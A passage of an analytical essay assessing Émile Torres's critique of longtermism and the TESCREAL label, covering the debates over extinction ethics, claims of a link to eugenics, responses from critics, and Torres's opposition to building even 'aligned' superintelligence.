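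Torres had another argument that did not depend on Beckstead. They believed that effective altruists were moving away from global poverty and towards longtermism, though Torres cited the statistics only from memory. If so, some poor people would lose help they might otherwise have received, and longtermists would have to justify that loss whatever anyone calls it.

But Torres departed from Ansley's meaning in the answer to Balwit, calling longtermism "the perfect religious worldview for wealthy white people". They suggested that it appeals to such people because it gives them another reason not to care about suffering in the Global South. Torres offered this as a sociological hypothesis and pointed to figures on the community's make-up, which can show who holds a belief but not why. Because the charge was about motives, it made the academic definition harder to use as a defence.

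### Climate change

The remaining disagreements would survive even if everyone quoted everyone else in full. On climate change, Balwit separated three questions.

The first is about values, namely whether longtermists care about climate change. She said that they do, and that they had helped raise millions for climate charities. They spend more on AI and pandemics partly because fewer other people do. By her figures, philanthropists give between $5 billion and $9 billion a year to climate work, while all longtermist causes received about $200 million.

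Torres replied that they had never accused longtermists of not caring at all. That is true, but Torres came close in *Current Affairs*, writing that, on the longtermist view, "we shouldn't be too concerned" even if billions of people died, as long as humanity survived to fulfil its potential. A longtermist would rank this below extinction, but could still consider it one of the worst things that could happen. Balwit made this point by arguing that someone who calls one event a genocide and another a murder is not saying that murder is fine.

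Her second, factual question is whether climate change could cause extinction, or a collapse from which civilisation never recovered. Longtermists disagree about this. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10 for AI. Torres called his method dubious, and a researcher at FHI who wrote a separate reply to the *Aeon* essay agreed. Yet Torres tentatively accepted that climate change was unlikely to stop humanity from eventually settling space and creating vast numbers of people.

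The third question is how to define "existential risk". Balwit said that if climate change will not cause extinction or permanent collapse, it is not an existential risk as longtermists define the term. Torres objected to that definition because it puts a nuclear war in which nine billion people starve in the same category as the comfortable world without new technology that Torres had imagined earlier. They said that climate change would "absolutely" be an existential risk under a more reasonable definition, but did not give one.

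The two therefore disagreed less about the facts than their tone suggests. They differed over how much weight to give a disaster that kills millions of people but leaves survivors to rebuild.

Torres won support outside the field. *Climate crisis and the dangers of tech-obsessed long-termism*, published in The Conversation, found the *Aeon* essay compelling and complained that people who do not take climate breakdown seriously had taken over the word "long-termist". This shows that the criticism persuaded someone who cared about the distant future, but the article took its description of longtermists from Torres, so it is not independent evidence of what they believe.

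### People who might never exist

Torres explained their deeper objection with two imaginary cases. Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan and sets it to explode in exactly 1,000 years, when it will kill a million people. Suzy creates a technology that, in exactly 1,000 years, will prevent a million people from being born. Each act removes the same total wellbeing from the world, so someone who cares only about that total must consider them equally bad. Torres thought this absurd. Many moral theories would permit torturing Joey to stop the bomb, under conditions that almost never occur in reality, but Torres believed that no one could be justified in torturing Suzy.

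Joey's victims do not exist yet, so Torres does give weight to people who will live a thousand years from now. But Torres rejects the idea that failing to create a happy person is as bad as killing one.

Balwit asked readers to imagine that everyone on Earth discovered they were sterile. Many people would suffer because they had wanted children. She thought there would be a further loss, because eventually nobody would be left to listen to music or laugh at a joke. She accused Torres of keeping "potential" abstract when it refers to billions of lives that would include such experiences. Torres denied that there would be any further loss and gave the example of Jack, who could have been born two decades ago but never was. Torres argued that Jack is not suffering and nobody mourns him.

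Someone could agree with both of them, thinking the end of humanity a great loss but Joey still much worse than Suzy, because Joey kills people and Suzy does not. Balwit, who is not a utilitarian, could say this, but a total utilitarian would find it harder. The example therefore counts more against the moral theory behind the usual calculation than against longtermism itself. Greaves and MacAskill maintain that their conclusion follows from a much broader set of views, and by the time of the 2023 interview with Robinson, Torres accepted that an effective altruist need not be a utilitarian.

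Torres's position faces what philosophers call the non-identity problem. A major climate policy changes where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few centuries the people alive will be different individuals from those who would have lived under another policy. If we keep burning coal, the people who endure the heat will exist only because we did, so it is hard to say that we made them worse off. Anyone who counts only harm to particular people will struggle to explain what we did wrong. Torres needs an answer because they want sacrifices now for the sake of people hundreds of years in the future. Beckstead had argued at length that views that count only such harm face extreme difficulties. Torres told Balwit that they were well aware of the problems and would be happy to discuss them, but did not do so there.

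Balwit concluded that Torres was really a longtermist, since they cared about the future and feared extinction. Torres replied in a post that they would call themselves a longtermist, though not of the sort whose view could provide reasons to bomb Germany, but later in the same post said they were not one. The two answers are compatible if the word has two meanings. Torres could accept that the long-term future is a key moral priority, which was all Balwit meant by it, but not that we have a duty to bring as many happy people as possible into existence.

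## From longtermism to TESCREAL: Torres's later case and its critics

Torres gave a much fuller account of what would be bad about the end of humanity in *Human Extinction*, which Routledge published in 2023. The book begins with the history of the idea of human extinction, which Torres argues people could hardly take seriously for most of Western history because they believed in immortal souls and in a God who would not allow it. In the 1850s physicists worked out that the Earth would eventually become too cold for life. A century later the hydrogen bomb gave people a way to end their own species, and in the 1980s geologists found evidence that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs and that another could kill us. Since around 2000, scholars have worried most about climate change and technologies that nobody has built yet. Sirius told Torres that the book seemed to move suddenly from geology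 into science fiction.

### Going extinct and being extinct

The rest of the book is about ethics and relies on a distinction between going extinct, which is a process, and being extinct, the state that follows. Torres imagines one world with 11 billion people and another with 10 billion, and a disaster that kills 10 billion in each. The first world has a billion survivors who can rebuild, while the second is empty. A longtermist will usually say the second disaster was vastly worse, because of all the people who will now never live. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, the two disasters are equally bad, because the same number of people died in the same way.

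Torres favours the equivalence view, which holds that extinction would be bad or wrong to exactly the extent that the way it came about was bad or wrong. Torres opposes extinction because almost any realistic way it could happen would involve billions of early deaths. But if everyone on Earth freely decided not to have children, and nobody suffered as a result, the equivalence view gives no reason to object. In the 2021 exchange with Balwit, Torres had already denied that the absence of future people would be a further loss.

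*The Observer* called Torres "pro-extinctionist", which is misleading. The term better describes the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm and that humanity ought to die out. The equivalence view implies only that an empty world would not be bad, and someone can believe that without wanting anyone to stop having children.

Torres now uses the same word for their opponents. They define "Silicon Valley pro-extinctionism" as the belief that some kind of posthuman should take over from our biological species. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes two versions. Some people would hand the world to AI systems that have nothing to do with us. Most, according to Torres, reject that and want the posthumans to be "extensions of us", for example people who have uploaded their minds to computers.

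Torres's example of the first version is Michael Druggan, who worked at Elon Musk's company xAI. In *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics* (2026), Torres reports that Druggan wanted to build a "worthy successor" and said that if it killed everyone for the atoms in our bodies, we should "accept that fate". Musk fired Druggan, but in October 2026 Musk himself described spreading superintelligence to the stars as a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Many readers took Musk to mean that humans exist to be replaced.

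The equivalence view easily condemns what Druggan said he would accept, because that would involve killing everyone. It has more trouble objecting to people who would leave each person a choice. Suppose that over several centuries people upload themselves one at a time, and the last biological humans decide not to have children. Our species would be gone, but nobody would have forced anyone, and the existence of digital minds afterwards can't make the absence of humans worse if that absence wasn't already bad. Torres could say that uploading would not preserve the person, in which case every upload would be a death, but otherwise the objection has to be about consent.

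Torres makes that objection in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), which discusses the scenario "AI 2040". As Torres reads it, "AI 2040" hopes that humanity will willingly hand all power to virtuous superintelligences. Torres writes that there are about 8.3 billion people on Earth and that about 8.3 billion of them don't want this. The second figure is rhetorical, since the people Torres is criticising do want it, but the objection would hold even if far fewer people were opposed. Someone who doesn't want to upload their mind can refuse, but once everyone else has handed power to AI, they have to live in the world it governs.

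### The seven ideologies

Torres developed the wider case with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI and the founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). The two coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for Truthdig, according to the magazine's article *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* In an earlier article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres admitted that they had swapped "a messy list of words for a single clunky term".

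Transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism are the familiar parts of TESCREAL. Extropianism is a libertarian kind of transhumanism that the philosopher Max More promoted from the late 1980s. Singularitarians expect technological progress, especially superhuman AI, to transform human life abruptly and soon. Modern cosmists want to spread intelligence through the universe and merge with machines. Rationalism here means a community that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to help people reason and make decisions better.

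Gebru and Torres published the full argument in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces the paper by asking how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly any intellectual task, became a dominant goal in AI. Gebru and Torres answer that the people who set the goal shared a set of ideas about humanity's future.

Some of the evidence is about who knew whom. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* describes a mailing list of about 100 people that included More, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The list is good evidence of a common origin, but being on it doesn't make a person's later work longtermist, since Julian Assange was also a member and WikiLeaks was not a longtermist project.

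The links to today's companies are more telling. Jaan Tallinn, who gave money to Bostrom's institute, also invested in DeepMind and Anthropic. Peter Thiel funded both Yudkowsky's research institute and DeepMind. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) highlights parts of a recent *New York Times* profile of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that describe his involvement in effective altruism and rationalism, and a night in 2007 when he enthusiastically told a friend about Ray Kurzweil's ideas. He co-founded Anthropic 14 years later, so his interest clearly came before the business.

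Torres sometimes claims more than this evidence supports. Torres wrote in November 2026 that every major company in the race "directly emerged" from the movement, and that profit became a significant motive only after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fit the first claim fairly well. Meta and Alibaba don't, because both were large businesses for years before they started building such models.

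### Eugenics

Gebru and Torres's most serious charge is that these ideas descend from eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Early eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, often through forced sterilisation. Gebru and Torres describe a second wave that began when genetic engineering made it possible to imagine changing people directly. In Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres called transhumanism "eugenics on steroids" because it aims to go beyond the human species as well as perfect it.

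An idea's descent from eugenics proves little by itself. Huxley also helped found the World Wildlife Fund, and his views on eugenics have no bearing on whether we should protect wildlife. Defenders of modern enhancement usually argue that parents would choose it for their own children, whereas the worst eugenic programmes relied on force. Gebru and Torres need to show that something objectionable remains once force is replaced by parental choice.

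They say that a habit of ranking people by intelligence survived, along with racist, sexist and ableist attitudes that often go with it. Bostrom's 2002 paper is some direct evidence of the habit. It listed "dysgenic" pressures among the existential risks, because less intelligent people might have more children. But he played the danger down, noting that IQ scores had been rising and that genetic engineering would probably arrive before any decline mattered. This is better evidence about one influential paper than about seven movements.

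Other research has nevertheless used the charge. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, draws on Gebru and Torres's history and argues that the promised utopia for "all of humanity" leaves out Black and other marginalised people. That claim is about who benefits, and it could be true even if Huxley had no influence on the movement.

Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, a recommendation that doesn't depend on their argument about eugenics. Their reason, as Jaiswal (2025) summarises it in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, is that a system with "undefined" applications cannot be safe in the way that an ordinary product can. Engineers who build a tool to transcribe Swahili know what it is for, so they can decide what would count as failure and measure how often it happens. Nobody can write a complete list of tests for a machine that is supposed to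 do everything. Developers can still test a general system for particular dangers, such as helping someone make a weapon, but a good result on those tests is little evidence of safety in uses that nobody thought to test.

### The objections, and Torres's answer

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh attacked the idea in a 2023 essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. Hughes runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, where Torres had once been an affiliate scholar. The two complained that critics were treating a complicated set of philosophies as a single reactionary bundle promoted by a Silicon Valley cabal. They wanted a left-wing futurism that could correct the faults of these philosophies, and they were still making that case in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

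Hughes, a transhumanist who rejects the politics of Musk and Thiel, is a good counterexample to a simple version of the theory. But the word "conspiracy" seems unfair, because Gebru and Torres rely mostly on published books and public investments, and people can share ideas and funders without conspiring. Globaia, which offers a simplified guide to the paper, notes that many people working on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies.

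Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*, finds more to like in the concept. The acronym can help an outsider notice assumptions shared by people who disagree about AI. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects AI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay it will be responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections.

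Brennan objects that Torres uses these shared assumptions to infer what everyone involved believes. Someone can worry about advanced AI without being a transhumanist or caring about space. Torres sometimes makes this mistake. In November 2026 they wrote that longtermism is "just libertarian (Extropian) transhumanism plus space expansionism" on utilitarian foundations. But the cautious version of Greaves and MacAskill's calculation assumes that humanity never leaves Earth, and it doesn't require anyone to be enhanced or libertarian.

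Brennan also says Torres mistakes philosophers' thought experiments for plans. Longtermists do discuss whether a tiny reduction in extinction risk could justify killing people, but they generally regard such conclusions as paradoxes to escape. They talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument past the point where it becomes monstrous. Brennan admits that nobody has found a principled point at which to stop. That admission helps Torres a little, because it means longtermists rely on good sense rather than their theory to reject such conclusions. But it is far from showing that any of them would commit an atrocity.

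The essay is less convincing about what divides the two sides. Brennan first says that the disagreement over climate change and AI is factual, so "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it", but later says that the whole dispute is about what utopia should look like. Neither description covers the moral question Torres has pressed since 2021, which is whether the non-existence of future people is a loss at all.

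Torres's current answer to doubts about the acronym is that TESCREAL names the dominant worldview in Silicon Valley, and that the seven parts are the ideologies it came from. A TESCREAList is then anyone who accepts that worldview. This answers some complaints, because people can share a worldview and still quarrel, as Yudkowsky and Andreessen do. But an effective altruist who gives to malaria charities and has no interest in posthumans would no longer count as a TESCREAList, even though effective altruism is one of the seven parts. The claim that the worldview is dominant would also need evidence from surveys. Brennan notes that many people in tech, including many who work on AI, have never heard of any of these ideologies. Torres could reply that the opinions of founders and funders matter more than those of employees, which is a narrower and more plausible claim.

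### Why Torres rejects "safe" superintelligence

In 2022 Torres wrote in the *Washington Post* that AI could wipe out humanity by accident. As safety researchers had for years, Torres argued that a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal might destroy us while pursuing it. By 2026 Torres was more concerned with what would happen if the safety researchers succeeded, saying that if a superintelligence is "aligned" with the TESCREAL worldview, our biological species will almost certainly die out.

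In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) argues from the history of the field that an aligned superintelligence is one that delivers a posthuman utopia. Early transhumanists saw that the technology they needed for this utopia might also kill everyone. A ban like the one Bill Joy proposed would have meant giving up the utopia, so they set out to build the technology safely. Torres's conclusion follows if alignment means preventing an existential catastrophe and if missing the utopia counts as one, as it does on Bostrom's definition.

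This is a fair account of what some of the founders wanted, and Torres quotes Yudkowsky's hope for a "glorious transhumanist future". Torres also limits the claim to AI safety "as traditionally conceived". But many people use "aligned" more modestly, to describe an AI that does what people want. By Torres's own estimate, hardly anyone wants digital beings to take over. A superintelligence aligned with humanity would therefore leave our species alone, and the danger Torres describes depends on whose wishes the machine would follow. That is a serious worry when a few companies are building it, but better technical safety work would neither cause nor solve the problem.

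The evidence about those few people is mixed. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) begins with an interview in which the columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether the human race should survive. Thiel hesitated for a long time before saying yes, then explained that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. This shows he wants radical transformation. Whether it would amount to extinction depends on how much a person can change and still be human, and on what happens to those who decline to change.

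Torres agrees with Yudkowsky that nobody should build superintelligence now, and for the next few decades the two could support much the same law. But Yudkowsky hopes the delay will eventually lead to his transhumanist future, whereas Torres supports a moratorium that might be permanent. The rationalist writer Scott Alexander rejects a permanent ban in an open letter to Steven Pinker, whom Torres had once criticised on behalf of the existential-risk field. Alexander thinks such a ban would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".

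Brennan asks how anyone would enforce such a moratorium. Torres had criticised Yudkowsky for supporting a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries that kept developing AI, even at some risk of nuclear war, and Brennan can't see how Torres's own moratorium would work without a similar threat. Torres wrote in October 2026 that they advocate only "debate and persuasion" against AI utopianism. That rules out violence by activists, but it doesn't address how governments that supported a moratorium would deal with those that refused to join.

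Brennan also objects to Torres's more sweeping remarks, such as the suggestion in 2021 that we might "slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan replies that for most of history only half of all children lived to 15, and now 96% do. This is a strong reply if Torres meant the remark literally. It has little force against a ban on superintelligence alone, because hospitals could still use technology such as incubators under that ban.

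### Harms in the present

Torres has called the quarrel between effective altruists and accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, a "family dispute". Effective altruists fear that superintelligence will kill us, while accelerationists think it will save us, so both talk mostly about AI that doesn't exist yet. According to Torres, both sides leave out the harms AI already causes, including bias, discrimination and environmental damage. Gebru and Torres add that companies can use talk of safety to avoid answering for these harms.

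The two sets of concerns need not compete. A ban on training larger models would also limit electricity use, whatever the government's reason for it. But it would not help someone who is turned down for a job because a system already in use misjudges Black applicants. A politician who listened only to the family dispute might overlook that person.

In December 2026 Torres applied a similar argument to the welfare of AI systems. They fear that utilitarians at the AI companies will persuade governments to give AI models moral standing, and that this will become an excuse for neglecting human needs. The worry makes sense because total utilitarians add up the welfare of every individual. If ten billion copies of a model could feel as much as we do, their combined interests would outweigh those of everyone alive. Torres thinks that Anthropic's model Claude almost certainly feels nothing. If Torres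 is wrong, though, the inconvenience to humans would not be a good reason to ignore its suffering.

In October, Torres (2026) announced in *Humor and Dread* that they were in talks with about 15 academics and activists to found an "anti-TESCREAL institute", and that the group had a little starting money. On 9 November the institute still had no name or website. Torres was looking for funders and hoped to influence the young progressives just elected to Congress. The institute might also publish Torres's book on the TESCREAL movement, which had been more or less finished since April but which Bloomsbury could not publish until spring 2028.
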